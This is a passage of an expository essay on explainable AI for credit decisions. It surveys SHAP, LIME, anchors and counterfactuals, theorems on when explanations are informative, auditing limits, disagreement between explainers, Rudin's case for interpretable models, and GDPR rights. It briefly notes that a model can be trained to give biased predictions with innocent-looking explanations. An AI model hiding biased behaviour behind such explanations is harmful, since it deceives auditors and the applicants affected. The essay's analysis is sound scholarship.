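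The experiments are stronger evidence about practice than the theorem is, because they used ordinary trained networks that nobody had designed to defeat an explainer. They provide less evidence about the tree-based models that many lenders use.

A score can also be correct about the model but mislead someone who takes it as evidence that the feature itself predicts the outcome. Suppose an applicant's reported income contains an error, and a second column records the size of that error. A good model will subtract the error from the reported income. SHAP gives the error column a score because the model uses it, even though the column has no association with default. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all attribute importance to such "suppressor" variables.

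Correlated features cause a further problem for rankings, since two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. (Completeness here is a property of the ranking, not the adding-up property of SHAP.)

### Running the model instead

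Someone with access to the model can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from attribution scores. To find out whether a pay rise would help, they can raise the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach, arguing that once users have stated exactly what they want to know, repeated evaluations of the model can do better than many complicated attribution methods.

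The number of model runs needed depends on the question. One run will show the effect of a particular pay rise, but showing how all the features behave together takes many more. Trying two values of each of ten features in every combination takes 1,024 runs, and each extra feature doubles the number. An exact SHAP calculation for ten features takes even more, because it has to consider 1,024 sets of features, which means over 100,000 runs with 100 rows of background data. For a model with hundreds of features, neither calculation is feasible in full, and the user has to ask a narrower question.

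Direct testing also requires the user to have a question in mind, and an explanation can prompt one, as it did in the cash-machine example. The theorem is about how well scores answer a question, so it doesn't rule out this use.

An applicant usually can't run the bank's model at all. They have the decision, the explanation and whatever they already know about the bank.

### Informative explanations

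In a paper revised on 30 November 2026, Günther and colleagues ask how much a person in this position learns from the explanation that they couldn't have learned from the decision alone. They track which models are still possible. The recipient starts with a class of models, F, based on what they already know, for example that the lender uses a decision tree. The decision narrows F to F_predict, the models that give this applicant this output. The explanation narrows F_predict to F_explain, the models that would also have produced the same explanation.

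The loan rule from the previous section, which requires a steady income and no recent default, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the recipient knows that the model outputs only 0 or 1, and that all four combinations are equally common in the background data. After an approval, the outputs for the other three combinations are unknown, so F_predict has eight members. The recipient then learns that each condition has a SHAP value of 0.375. These add up to 0.75, so the average output must be 0.25, which is possible only if the other three outputs are all 0. F_explain therefore contains only the lender's actual rule.

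The recipient can identify the rule from the two scores only if they also know that the outputs are always 0 or 1. Otherwise, infinitely many models fit the scores, including the additive one.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it excludes at least one model. This is a very weak requirement. For example, a decision tree's output is flat between its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero counts as non-trivial, but it is uninformative because it excludes only the trees that have a cut exactly at the applicant's values.

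Their main definition is stricter. Draw a random sample S of n other inputs and list every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if the list is sometimes shorter after the explanation than before it:

P(F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S) > 0

Here "on S" means looking only at the outputs for the sampled inputs. If the explanation is uninformative, every combination of outputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it, for practically any sample of any size.

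Gradient explanations are uninformative about the model's outputs for other people if the model could be any differentiable function. Any model g that gives the applicant the right output can be changed to have the right gradient there too, without changing its outputs for any finite list of other people. The change replaces g with the lender's true model in a region around the applicant small enough to contain nobody on the list, and joins the two smoothly at the edge. The gradient therefore rules out nothing about the outputs for those people. Knowing that the model is almost linear doesn't help, because a tiny wiggle at the applicant's position can have almost any slope.

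If every feature varies continuously, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it compares the applicant with background data from the whole population. To compute the scores, it runs the model only on inputs that share at least one value with the applicant, and on the background data to get the average. Nobody else has exactly the applicant's income or debt, so a deep enough tree can assign any output to a tiny region around each person on a list without changing the applicant's scores.

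The proof depends on features that vary continuously, but many credit features are counts or yes-or-no answers, which people often share, as in the two-condition loan rule. SHAP can also become uninformative for the opposite reason. Günther and colleagues prove this for models that are constant on each square of a grid, have an average output of zero, and receive data in which two features are always equal. SHAP runs such a model on combinations of values that never occur in reality, so someone could change the outputs there to obtain any scores they liked without changing any real person's prediction.

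An anchor with precision below 1 is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because knowing that 95% of the people covered by its rule get the same decision doesn't identify the other 5%. If the precision is exactly 1, the anchor is informative, because the recipient knows the decision for everyone the rule covers.

If a counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, every input closer to the applicant's gets the same decision as the applicant. If the search hasn't found the nearest one, the recipient learns the model's decision at the counterfactual but not at the points around it. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and still refuse them at £46,000.

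| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; polynomials of any degree | Functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the slope changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models made from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if precision is strictly between 0 and 1 | Trees of limited depth; trees of any depth, if precision is 1 |
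| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a known limit on steepness, if the score at the counterfactual is also given |
| Counterfactual, nearest | None of these classes | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

"Uninformative" is a technical term here and can sound harsher than it is. If an anchor has a precision of 0.95, a randomly chosen applicant who satisfies the rule has a 95% chance of getting the same decision. Most people would count that as information, but the anchor is still uninformative under the definition because a sufficiently deep tree could treat every person on any finite list differently. Similarly, subtracting all the SHAP scores from the applicant's output gives the model's average output over the background data, but knowing that average excludes no combination of outputs on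 a finite sample. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework requires certainty and leave a version based on high probability for future research.

The definition is generous in another way. Any restriction counts, even one that applies only in a tiny region around the applicant, and the recipient may have no practical way of working out what the restriction is. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary for a good explanation but nowhere near sufficient. (An earlier version of their paper used a different test, based on how well the remaining models could fit random labels. Their positive results hold under both.)

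### What extra knowledge adds

The explanations in the right-hand column of the table become informative mostly because the recipient knows that the model is simple in some respect. Suppose the bank adds to its counterfactual that an income of £45,000 would have put the applicant's score 0.2 above the cut-off, and that the model's score never changes by more than 0.05 for each £1,000 of income. The applicant can now work out that any income between £41,000 and £49,000 would have been enough, other things being equal. Without the 0.05 limit, they would know only that £45,000 would have been enough.

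A limit on tree depth can be much less useful. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and so at most 2ᴷ different outputs. The proof that SHAP is informative for such trees relies on a sample large enough to use up all the leaves, which takes about eight people for a tree of depth 3 but over a million for depth 20. Many lenders' models add up hundreds of trees. A sum of 500 trees of depth 6 can be written as a single decision tree, but that tree could need up to 3,000 levels. Every trained model has a limited depth in this sense, so the limit's usefulness depends on how tight it is and whether the recipient knows it.

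Another way to restore information is to add to the explanation without changing the class of models. Günther and colleagues show that, for smooth models with limited steepness, a gradient is informative if the provider also states a distance within which it changes only slowly. The applicant then knows over what distance they can rely on the gradient.

Smoothness also makes good local explanations easier to write. According to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), if the number of features is fixed, the complexity of an adequate local explanation grows only logarithmically as the model gets steeper or the permitted error gets smaller. The complexity of a global explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. So a smooth model may well have a short, accurate local explanation, but a reader can't rely on that explanation without knowing that the model is smooth.

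Documenting the method better only partly solves this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and recommends publishing these, such as the reference inputs, with the scores. That would prevent many misreadings, including some in the table of incomes. But a description of the reference inputs does not show how quickly the model's behavior changes from one applicant to the next.

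Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Günther and colleagues extend nearly all their negative results to any finite number of explanations, though for anchors the rules must not overlap. The proofs work as before, because a rich enough model can satisfy each explanation in its own tiny region and do anything elsewhere.

The theorem is consistent with Molnar's plots, in which SHAP values for many people trace the curves of an additive model. Each SHAP value gives the exact height of one curve at one point, apart from a constant, and the reader fills in the curve between points. That is reasonable if the curve is smooth. But the theorem covers additive models whose curves can jump between any two points, and the SHAP values alone can't rule out such jumps.

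Many trained models are probably far smoother than these, and some evidence suggests that smoothness matters in the way the theorems imply. Günther and colleagues cite research on image classifiers, where people can often make sense of the gradients of networks trained to resist small disturbances, while the gradients of ordinary networks are often noisy and unreadable. This evidence is only suggestive, because their theorems are about tabular data.

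### Checking explanations from outside

A bank could promise that its model is smooth, or that a rule holds for 95% of similar cases. An applicant with no reason to trust the bank would want someone to check. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how much data an auditor needs for such a check if they can't examine the model.

The auditor receives a random sample of people with the model's decision and explanation for each, which is roughly what a consumer group could collect from its members. Each explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. Anchors fit this description directly, and gradients and LIME fit it if we read them as linear approximations that hold near the person. SHAP doesn't fit because its scores don't come with a region or a rule that predicts decisions.

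In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's procedure, an auditor estimates what share of all explanations fail. The auditor first decides how much error is acceptable. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, an explanation fails if its rule is wrong for more than 10% of the people in its region. The auditor then splits the sample in two and uses the people in one half to check the explanations given to the other half.

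The difficulty is finding enough people in each region. The anchor for our small loan rule covers a quarter of applicants, so a sample of 400 would contain about 100 people to check it against. If a region covers one person in a billion, the sample will almost certainly contain nobody from it except the person who received the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define an explainer's locality, λ, as the share of the population in its smallest region, and prove that the data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Their procedure succeeds with about that much data, and any auditor with much less will probably produce a wrong estimate for at least one combination of model and explainer.

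They then show how small the regions can become, using data that lie on three concentric spheres. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. Suppose an explainer uses a straight boundary to describe the model near a point on the outer sphere. Either its rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 10 features, that is at most about one person in 20,000. With 21 features, it is at most about one in 3.5 billion, which leaves no more than two or three people in the whole world to check the explanation against.

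Real data don't lie on concentric spheres, and the example doesn't show that a typical credit model is this bad. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect anchors to remain auditable on tabular data with few features. They are mainly pessimistic about high-dimensional data such as images, where an explanation may fit one picture and hardly any other natural picture. They conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations in such settings, and only an auditor with more access to the model could.

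Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, support the negative result with a more general theory. They study how much data it takes to estimate the average output in a neighbourhood around each input, which an auditor must do to check an anchor's precision. It takes more data when there are many small, separate neighbourhoods. In some cases no fixed amount is enough, even for someone who knows the model's output for every input, because the averages also depend on how common the inputs are. An auditor with full access to a bank's model might therefore still need good data about the bank's applicants.

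*ExpProof* (2025) describes a cryptographic protocol that lets a company prove it computed an explanation correctly while keeping its model secret. This would stop a bank from inventing explanations but, as *ExpProof* acknowledges, not from training a model to make biased predictions and produce innocent-looking explanations. A correctly computed explanation can also be uninformative, since Günther and colleagues' results assume exact calculation throughout.

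### Why the use matters

Günther and colleagues consider local explanations a helpful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. They are more worried about legal and safety-critical settings, where people expect an explanation to be reliable and may act on it.

Their theorems fit this distinction fairly well, because they are about someone who has only predictions and explanations. The applicant is in that position, but an engineer can also run the model.

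But the remark about debugging is a judgement that the paper does not prove. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a reason for caution, because it also covers the search for spurious features, which is a large part of debugging. If the scores identify real faults no more often than chance, an engineer would do just as well testing features picked at random.

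## Approximation, disagreement and the case for interpretable models

A lender could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known argument for doing so. It concerns decisions with serious consequences, such as those about bail, medical treatment and credit, and runs roughly as follows:

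1. If an explanation matched a complex model on every input, people could use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
2. The people who rely on the explanation can't tell which inputs those are.
3. For most of these decisions, developers can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the complex one.
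4. Developers should therefore use the interpretable model.

Rudin supports the concern about hidden errors by arguing that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who can't tell which 10% is wrong can't trust the rest. Rudin adds that this person can't trust the model either, but that doesn't follow. A bad explanation isn't evidence that the model predicts badly, and a bank can measure its model's accuracy without explaining the model's predictions.

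### Wrong, or only incomplete

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the first model's behaviour. LIME's surrogate, which makes errors on the two-condition loan rule, fits this description.

Counterfactuals and SHAP scores don't imitate the model, so they can be exactly right while leaving out most of it. But their accuracy does little for transparency, because an applicant would need the missing part to know how the model works, and because the impossibility theorems also apply to exact SHAP scores.

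An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reason for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a simple rule based on race could reproduce many of the predictions. An explanation that someone "is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would fit those predictions but misdescribe how the model made them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

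If LIME varies only the model's own inputs, it gives no credit to a feature the model ignores, because changing that feature leaves the output the same. The same is true of the version of SHAP that fills gaps from the background data. The conditional version of SHAP can still credit an ignored feature, as it did with the duplicate feature.

Rudin would like people to stop calling such approximations explanations, and suggests "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. That would suit LIME quite well.

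### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often learn from descriptions that they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that the particles of a gas don't interact, yet it explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses the philosopher Fleisher's defence of LIME along these lines. Like scientific idealisations, LIME replaces a complicated model with a simple one, highlights the features that made a difference, and concentrates on one pattern in the model's behaviour. On this view, an explanation isn't flawed merely because it contains falsehoods.

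Sullivan accepts this but asks whether the explainers distort only what they can safely distort. The gas law leaves out interactions that hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature, and physicists know that it fails at high pressure. In a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, the national health institute saved computation by treating nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification was not safe, because it made roads look less responsible for the pollution and farms more so. The institute later dropped it.

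Sullivan proposes several tests for telling good idealisations from bad ones. The strictest requires the explanation model to give the same output as the original for every input, which LIME's surrogates are not designed to do. Another test is to remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same. A looser standard requires only that a test succeed with some minimum probability.

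On the loan rule, SHAP fails the removal test if everyone in the background data has a steady income, because it then gives that income a score of zero. It passes with more varied background data. LIME fails if the user allows it only one feature. Someone who sees only the finished chart can't tell which of these cases applies.

Sullivan finds that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all risk failing as idealisations. The looser, probabilistic standard may be good enough for debugging, but a person affected by a decision may want the actual reason for it rather than the most probable one. The comparison with science shows that an approximate explanation could give people a real understanding of a model. But users of LIME and SHAP seldom know where the approximation fails, so the comparison doesn't show that either tool has provided this understanding in a given case.

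### What doctors and scientists get from explanations

Some critics think explanations do harm by making people believe they understand a model when they don't. In medicine, Babic and colleagues (2021) call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" and the understanding they provide "ersatz". Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply to this charge but acknowledge some evidence for it, including a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explainers produced reassuring explanations of untrained models.

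They reply that doctors can benefit from an explanation that doesn't replicate the model's reasoning. One benefit is functional understanding, such as being able to predict how the output will change when the input does. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at this. The results probably depend on the type of explanation, since Xuan and colleagues' readers drew conclusions about the effects of changing the input from SHAP charts that didn't support those conclusions.

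Explanations can also improve accuracy. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also had heatmaps. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge contrary results, including a study in which people and AI together performed worse with explanations than without them.

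They also argue that an explanation can help a doctor justify a decision, if the doctor combines it with information about the system's design, training data and reliability. In their view, critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, because human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement.

A footnote in the same article describes a case where that comparison fails. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about their own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but the manager would still say no if more money arrived, so the stated reason is a poor guide to action. A loan applicant has the same problem if they spend a year correcting something that didn't drive the refusal.

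The article therefore makes a reasonable case that explanations can be useful to doctors. It doesn't make the models transparent in the sense of showing how they work, and makes little attempt to. People can predict a model's responses and catch its mistakes without knowing its mechanism.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends explanations as a source of hypotheses that scientists can test. Its main example is research by Klein and colleagues on images of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Much of the earlier thinking about the disease centred on beta cells, which make insulin. The explanations suggested that the best model relied on two other types of hormone-producing cell and on nerve structures.

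Klein and colleagues used the explanations to choose which tissue features to measure, rather than treating them as findings. One such feature was the distance from fat cells to the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. They then tested these measurements with statistical models that accounted for age, sex and body mass index, and found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

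Once the researchers had measured the distances, their result no longer depended on whether the explanations were faithful. The same is true for an engineer who uses an explanation as a debugging signal and then tests the model directly. Explanations used this way are useful even if many of them are wrong, provided the tests are practical to run and enough of the explanations give good leads. Oh admits to relying on a single case study and concedes that "bounded factivity", the idea that an explanation can be true within stated limits, still lacks measurable criteria.

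Oh also answers Rudin more directly, arguing that an interpretable model is itself only an approximation of the world, so it seems odd to accept that approximation and reject an explanation for approximating a model. But this conflates faithfulness to the model with faithfulness to the process that produced the data, which Watson (2022) separates in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*. The comparison is fair for a biologist, who wants to know about the pancreas. A loan applicant, however, wants to know about the bank's model, because the bank used it to turn them down. Although an interpretable model may be wrong about who will default, it accurately shows how its prediction was calculated.

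### Finding the errors

Rudin's argument also depends on the claim that users can't tell where an explanation is wrong. Watson points out that the great majority of methods don't estimate how often their explanations are wrong. LIME can report how well its surrogate fits the model's outputs, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that the surrogate identifies the right features.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, tested this with 2,000 artificial models. Each model was a formula that added up several terms, such as x₁ + exp(x₄) + x₄/x₁, with some terms using one feature and others combining several. From the formula, they could calculate how much each term contributed for any input and compare this with the explanation. If a term combined features, they compared the total for the whole group, because the formula doesn't specify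 each feature's share.

The explanations became less accurate as the models had more features, more interactions, or interactions among more features. SHAP did best. LIME failed to explain 61% of the models, and the larger ones it did explain were simpler, which is the only reason it appeared to improve with more features.

For models trained on real data, Carmichael and Scheirer measured the cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. For an additive model trained on FICO's home-loan data, the average distance was 0.003 for SHAP and 0.949 for LIME. For a neural network trained on the same data, it was 0.001 for SHAP and 0.193 for LIME. An explainer whose contributions added up to accurate predictions didn't necessarily get the individual contributions right.

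The comparison favours SHAP more than it may seem to. SHAP necessarily recovers the curves of an additive model up to a constant, which Carmichael and Scheirer add back. It would even score perfectly on the two-condition loan rule, because its scores and the background average add up to the correct total for the pair, and the test doesn't measure how that total is split. Exact SHAP scores would pass on every formula of this type, so the errors that grew with the number of features presumably came from approximating the scores.

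LIME, by contrast, is scored on contributions, which it wasn't designed to estimate. It estimates slopes, and Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each slope by the feature's value to get a contribution. Suppose a model contains the term x² and x is 3. The true contribution is 9, but the slope is 6, and 6 times 3 is 18, so LIME could score badly even if its slope were exactly right.

Some of the failures would still matter to an engineer. One neural network predicted house prices in Boston from data that included a feature based on the proportion of Black residents. SHAP traced the feature's effect on the predictions fairly well. LIME found only its average contribution, and another explainer, MAPLE, missed the effect altogether. An engineer who used MAPLE to check whether the network relied on race would have been falsely reassured.

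Explanations can also differ sharply for two almost identical inputs. Leonelli calls this instability a structural consequence of approximating a complex function with a simpler one, and cites a 2018 study in support. Oh cites Wei and colleagues (2024), who found that many popular methods still gave unstable explanations.

Instability has several causes, so calling it "structural" is too strong. Some of the variation in LIME's explanations comes from drawing altered inputs at random, and a larger sample reduces it. In other cases the model behaves differently a short distance away, and a faithful explanation should change with it. For a smooth model, exact SHAP values can't jump if the background data stay the same. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, so does every average that SHAP uses. Each score is a weighted average of differences between two such averages,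 so it changes by at most 2L per unit. Gradients have no such limit, because a slope can reverse over a short distance while the output barely moves. The limit also doesn't apply to SHAP values for decision trees, because the trees' outputs jump.

An engineer can tell which cause is responsible by rerunning the explainer with more samples and testing the model on nearby inputs, but two applicants who receive different explanations for nearly identical files cannot run these checks. Someone can also deliberately make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

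### When explainers disagree

One way to look for errors is to run several explainers on the same decision and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always did this, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The data scientists didn't expect the scores to match, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. One data scientist described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

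Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. To see how they work, suppose two explainers score the same refusal:

| Factor | First explainer | Second explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 2 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 3 |
| Income | −1.5 | 1 |
| Short history | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The measures below use the top three factors, ranked by the size of their scores, except for the last two measures, which use all four.

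| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.8 |
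| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.83 |

The same two explanations can agree completely by one measure and not at all by another, so a claim that explainers agree "80% of the time" means little without knowing which measure was used.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explainers: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. They used four datasets: two tabular, one of news articles and one of photographs. Where an explainer relied on sampling, they generally increased the sample size until the explanations stopped changing much, so random noise can't account for most of the disagreement.

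The first dataset had seven features describing 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether COMPAS had rated each defendant as high or low risk. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement on the top five was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, but that isn't very reassuring, because any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and lists drawn at random would average an agreement of about 0.71.

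Disagreement was generally stronger on the second dataset, which had 20 features for 1,000 German loan applicants. It was stronger again for the news articles, where most pairs of explainers had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. (This is still above chance. The average text had about 44 words, so random rankings would score about 0.02.)

On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001. The agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is still weak evidence that their explanations are right. Both methods switch the same patches on and off, so neither would reveal that a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

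Disagreement between methods is also weaker evidence of error than it looks, because they can correctly measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The same split appears in a simple linear model, whose weights can be read directly. The first pair returns the weight of each feature. If the baseline is zero, the second returns the weight multiplied by the feature's value. An applicant with no late payments therefore gets a score of zero for late payments from the second pair, however heavily the model weighs them.

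Some of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues measured comes from comparing a slope with a contribution. They suggest that more complex models make it harder for any explainer to find the true explanation, and disagreement was indeed similar or stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression. But there may be no single true explanation until the user says what they want to know.

People who use explainers don't usually settle disagreements by asking that. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people (24 according to the paper's introduction), about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently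 it came out. Another third were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is especially risky when the purpose is to find faults. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) warns that researchers fit their methods to what people find intuitive, at the expense of faithfulness to the model. An engineer who does the same will tend to discard explanations that show something unexpected. One of Krishna and colleagues' participants noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and said this could be a sign of biased data. The data would be worth checking for bias whichever explainer is better.

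Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses revealed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. The figure comes from the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The result fits with the rest of the study, but the sample is very small.

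*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers control, during training, over how much explainers disagree about a model. It takes no position on whether explanations provide transparency and treats them as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation methods. More agreement would give engineers fewer confusing results, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are correct, since two explainers can make the same mistake.

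### Are interpretable models as accurate?

If interpretable models are accurate enough, a bank can avoid all these difficulties. Rudin claims that they are, mainly for structured data with meaningful features, like the columns of a loan application. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped far more than changing the algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could correct.

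Rudin's best-known example is a model with three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest only for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it, so the comparison doesn't test simple models against complex ones.

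In 2018, FICO held a competition closer to the bank's situation, asking entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data.

Krishna and colleagues' study offers a small independent check, because they published the accuracy of the models they trained:

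| Model | COMPAS data | German loan data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression, the simplest of the four, tied for first on one dataset and came within a point of first on the other. The German test set had only 200 applicants, so the five-point gap between logistic regression and boosted trees amounts to ten people and may be chance. These results support Rudin's argument for small tabular datasets. We can't tell from them how interpretable models compare with the best models large lenders could train in 2026 with far more data.

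Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. When many different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, there must be many good models, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large enough, it probably includes a simple model. The argument is plausible, but a particular dataset may have no such model, and developers still have to find it if it exists.

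To find the three-rule model, a program called CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. Older methods add rules one at a time and can end up with 200 conditions when five would be as accurate.

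A model with 200 conditions has an interpretable form, but hardly anyone could follow it. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that a program can extract each contribution from their own "white box" models, but a person may not understand them. Rudin proposes limiting the model's size as well as its form. If a bank can't do that without losing accuracy, its staff will probably be reading summaries of the model again, though they can at least check those summaries against the model's own rules.

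The choice is often harder outside tabular data. For images, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, and reports that they were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. For large language models, Leonelli thinks Rudin's alternative no longer exists in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree."

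Rudin suggests two rules for important decisions. The stronger one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This weaker rule would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement. If the bank's additive model is as accurate as its neural network, the bank can switch to it without any loss of accuracy for applicants, and no longer needs to defend its SHAP charts as an account of how the model works.

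Rudin is less opposed to using explanations to find faults. For example, a neural network that read chest X-rays picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and identified the type of machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) call for researchers to develop more explanation methods for this kind of questioning. Rudin still objects that an engineer with a black box and an explainer has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. This is a real drawback, though a smaller one if the engineer can cover up the word and run the network again.

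## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too poor. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the agency had reached its result, and the dispute went to the EU's highest court.

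Cases like this are the best argument for the normative stance on explanations, because CK, unlike an engineer, had only what the companies chose to tell her. Most people would agree that the companies owed her something, but it's harder to say what, because someone in her position may want any of four things.

### Four things a refused applicant may want

The invented loan applicant from the first section could ask the bank for all four:

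| What the bank might owe | The applicant's question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A true account of the reasons | What made the model refuse me? | The delinquency, the inquiries, and a short history combined with high utilisation |
| A justification | Was it legitimate to refuse me this way? | These are lawful signs of risk, and tests show that the model predicts default well |
| Recourse | What can I change to get a loan next time? | Pay down the card balances |
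| Grounds to contest | Was the decision a mistake? | The utilisation figure on file belongs to someone else |

A bank can provide one of these without the others. For example, a letter that names only the delinquency and the inquiries is true and lawful but gives no grounds to contest a wrong utilisation figure.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish justification, recourse and contestability. They use "justification" for the case for using a model on a whole population, which depends on the model's accuracy, fairness and legitimacy. Experts have to make that case, and the public is entitled to know that they have made it. Recourse and contestability concern decisions about one person; recourse is about changing a future decision, and contestability is about changing a past one. Someone planning a new application wants to know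 what they can change, such as their savings, while someone who suspects discrimination wants to know what would have happened if they had been of another race or age.

### What the law requires

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

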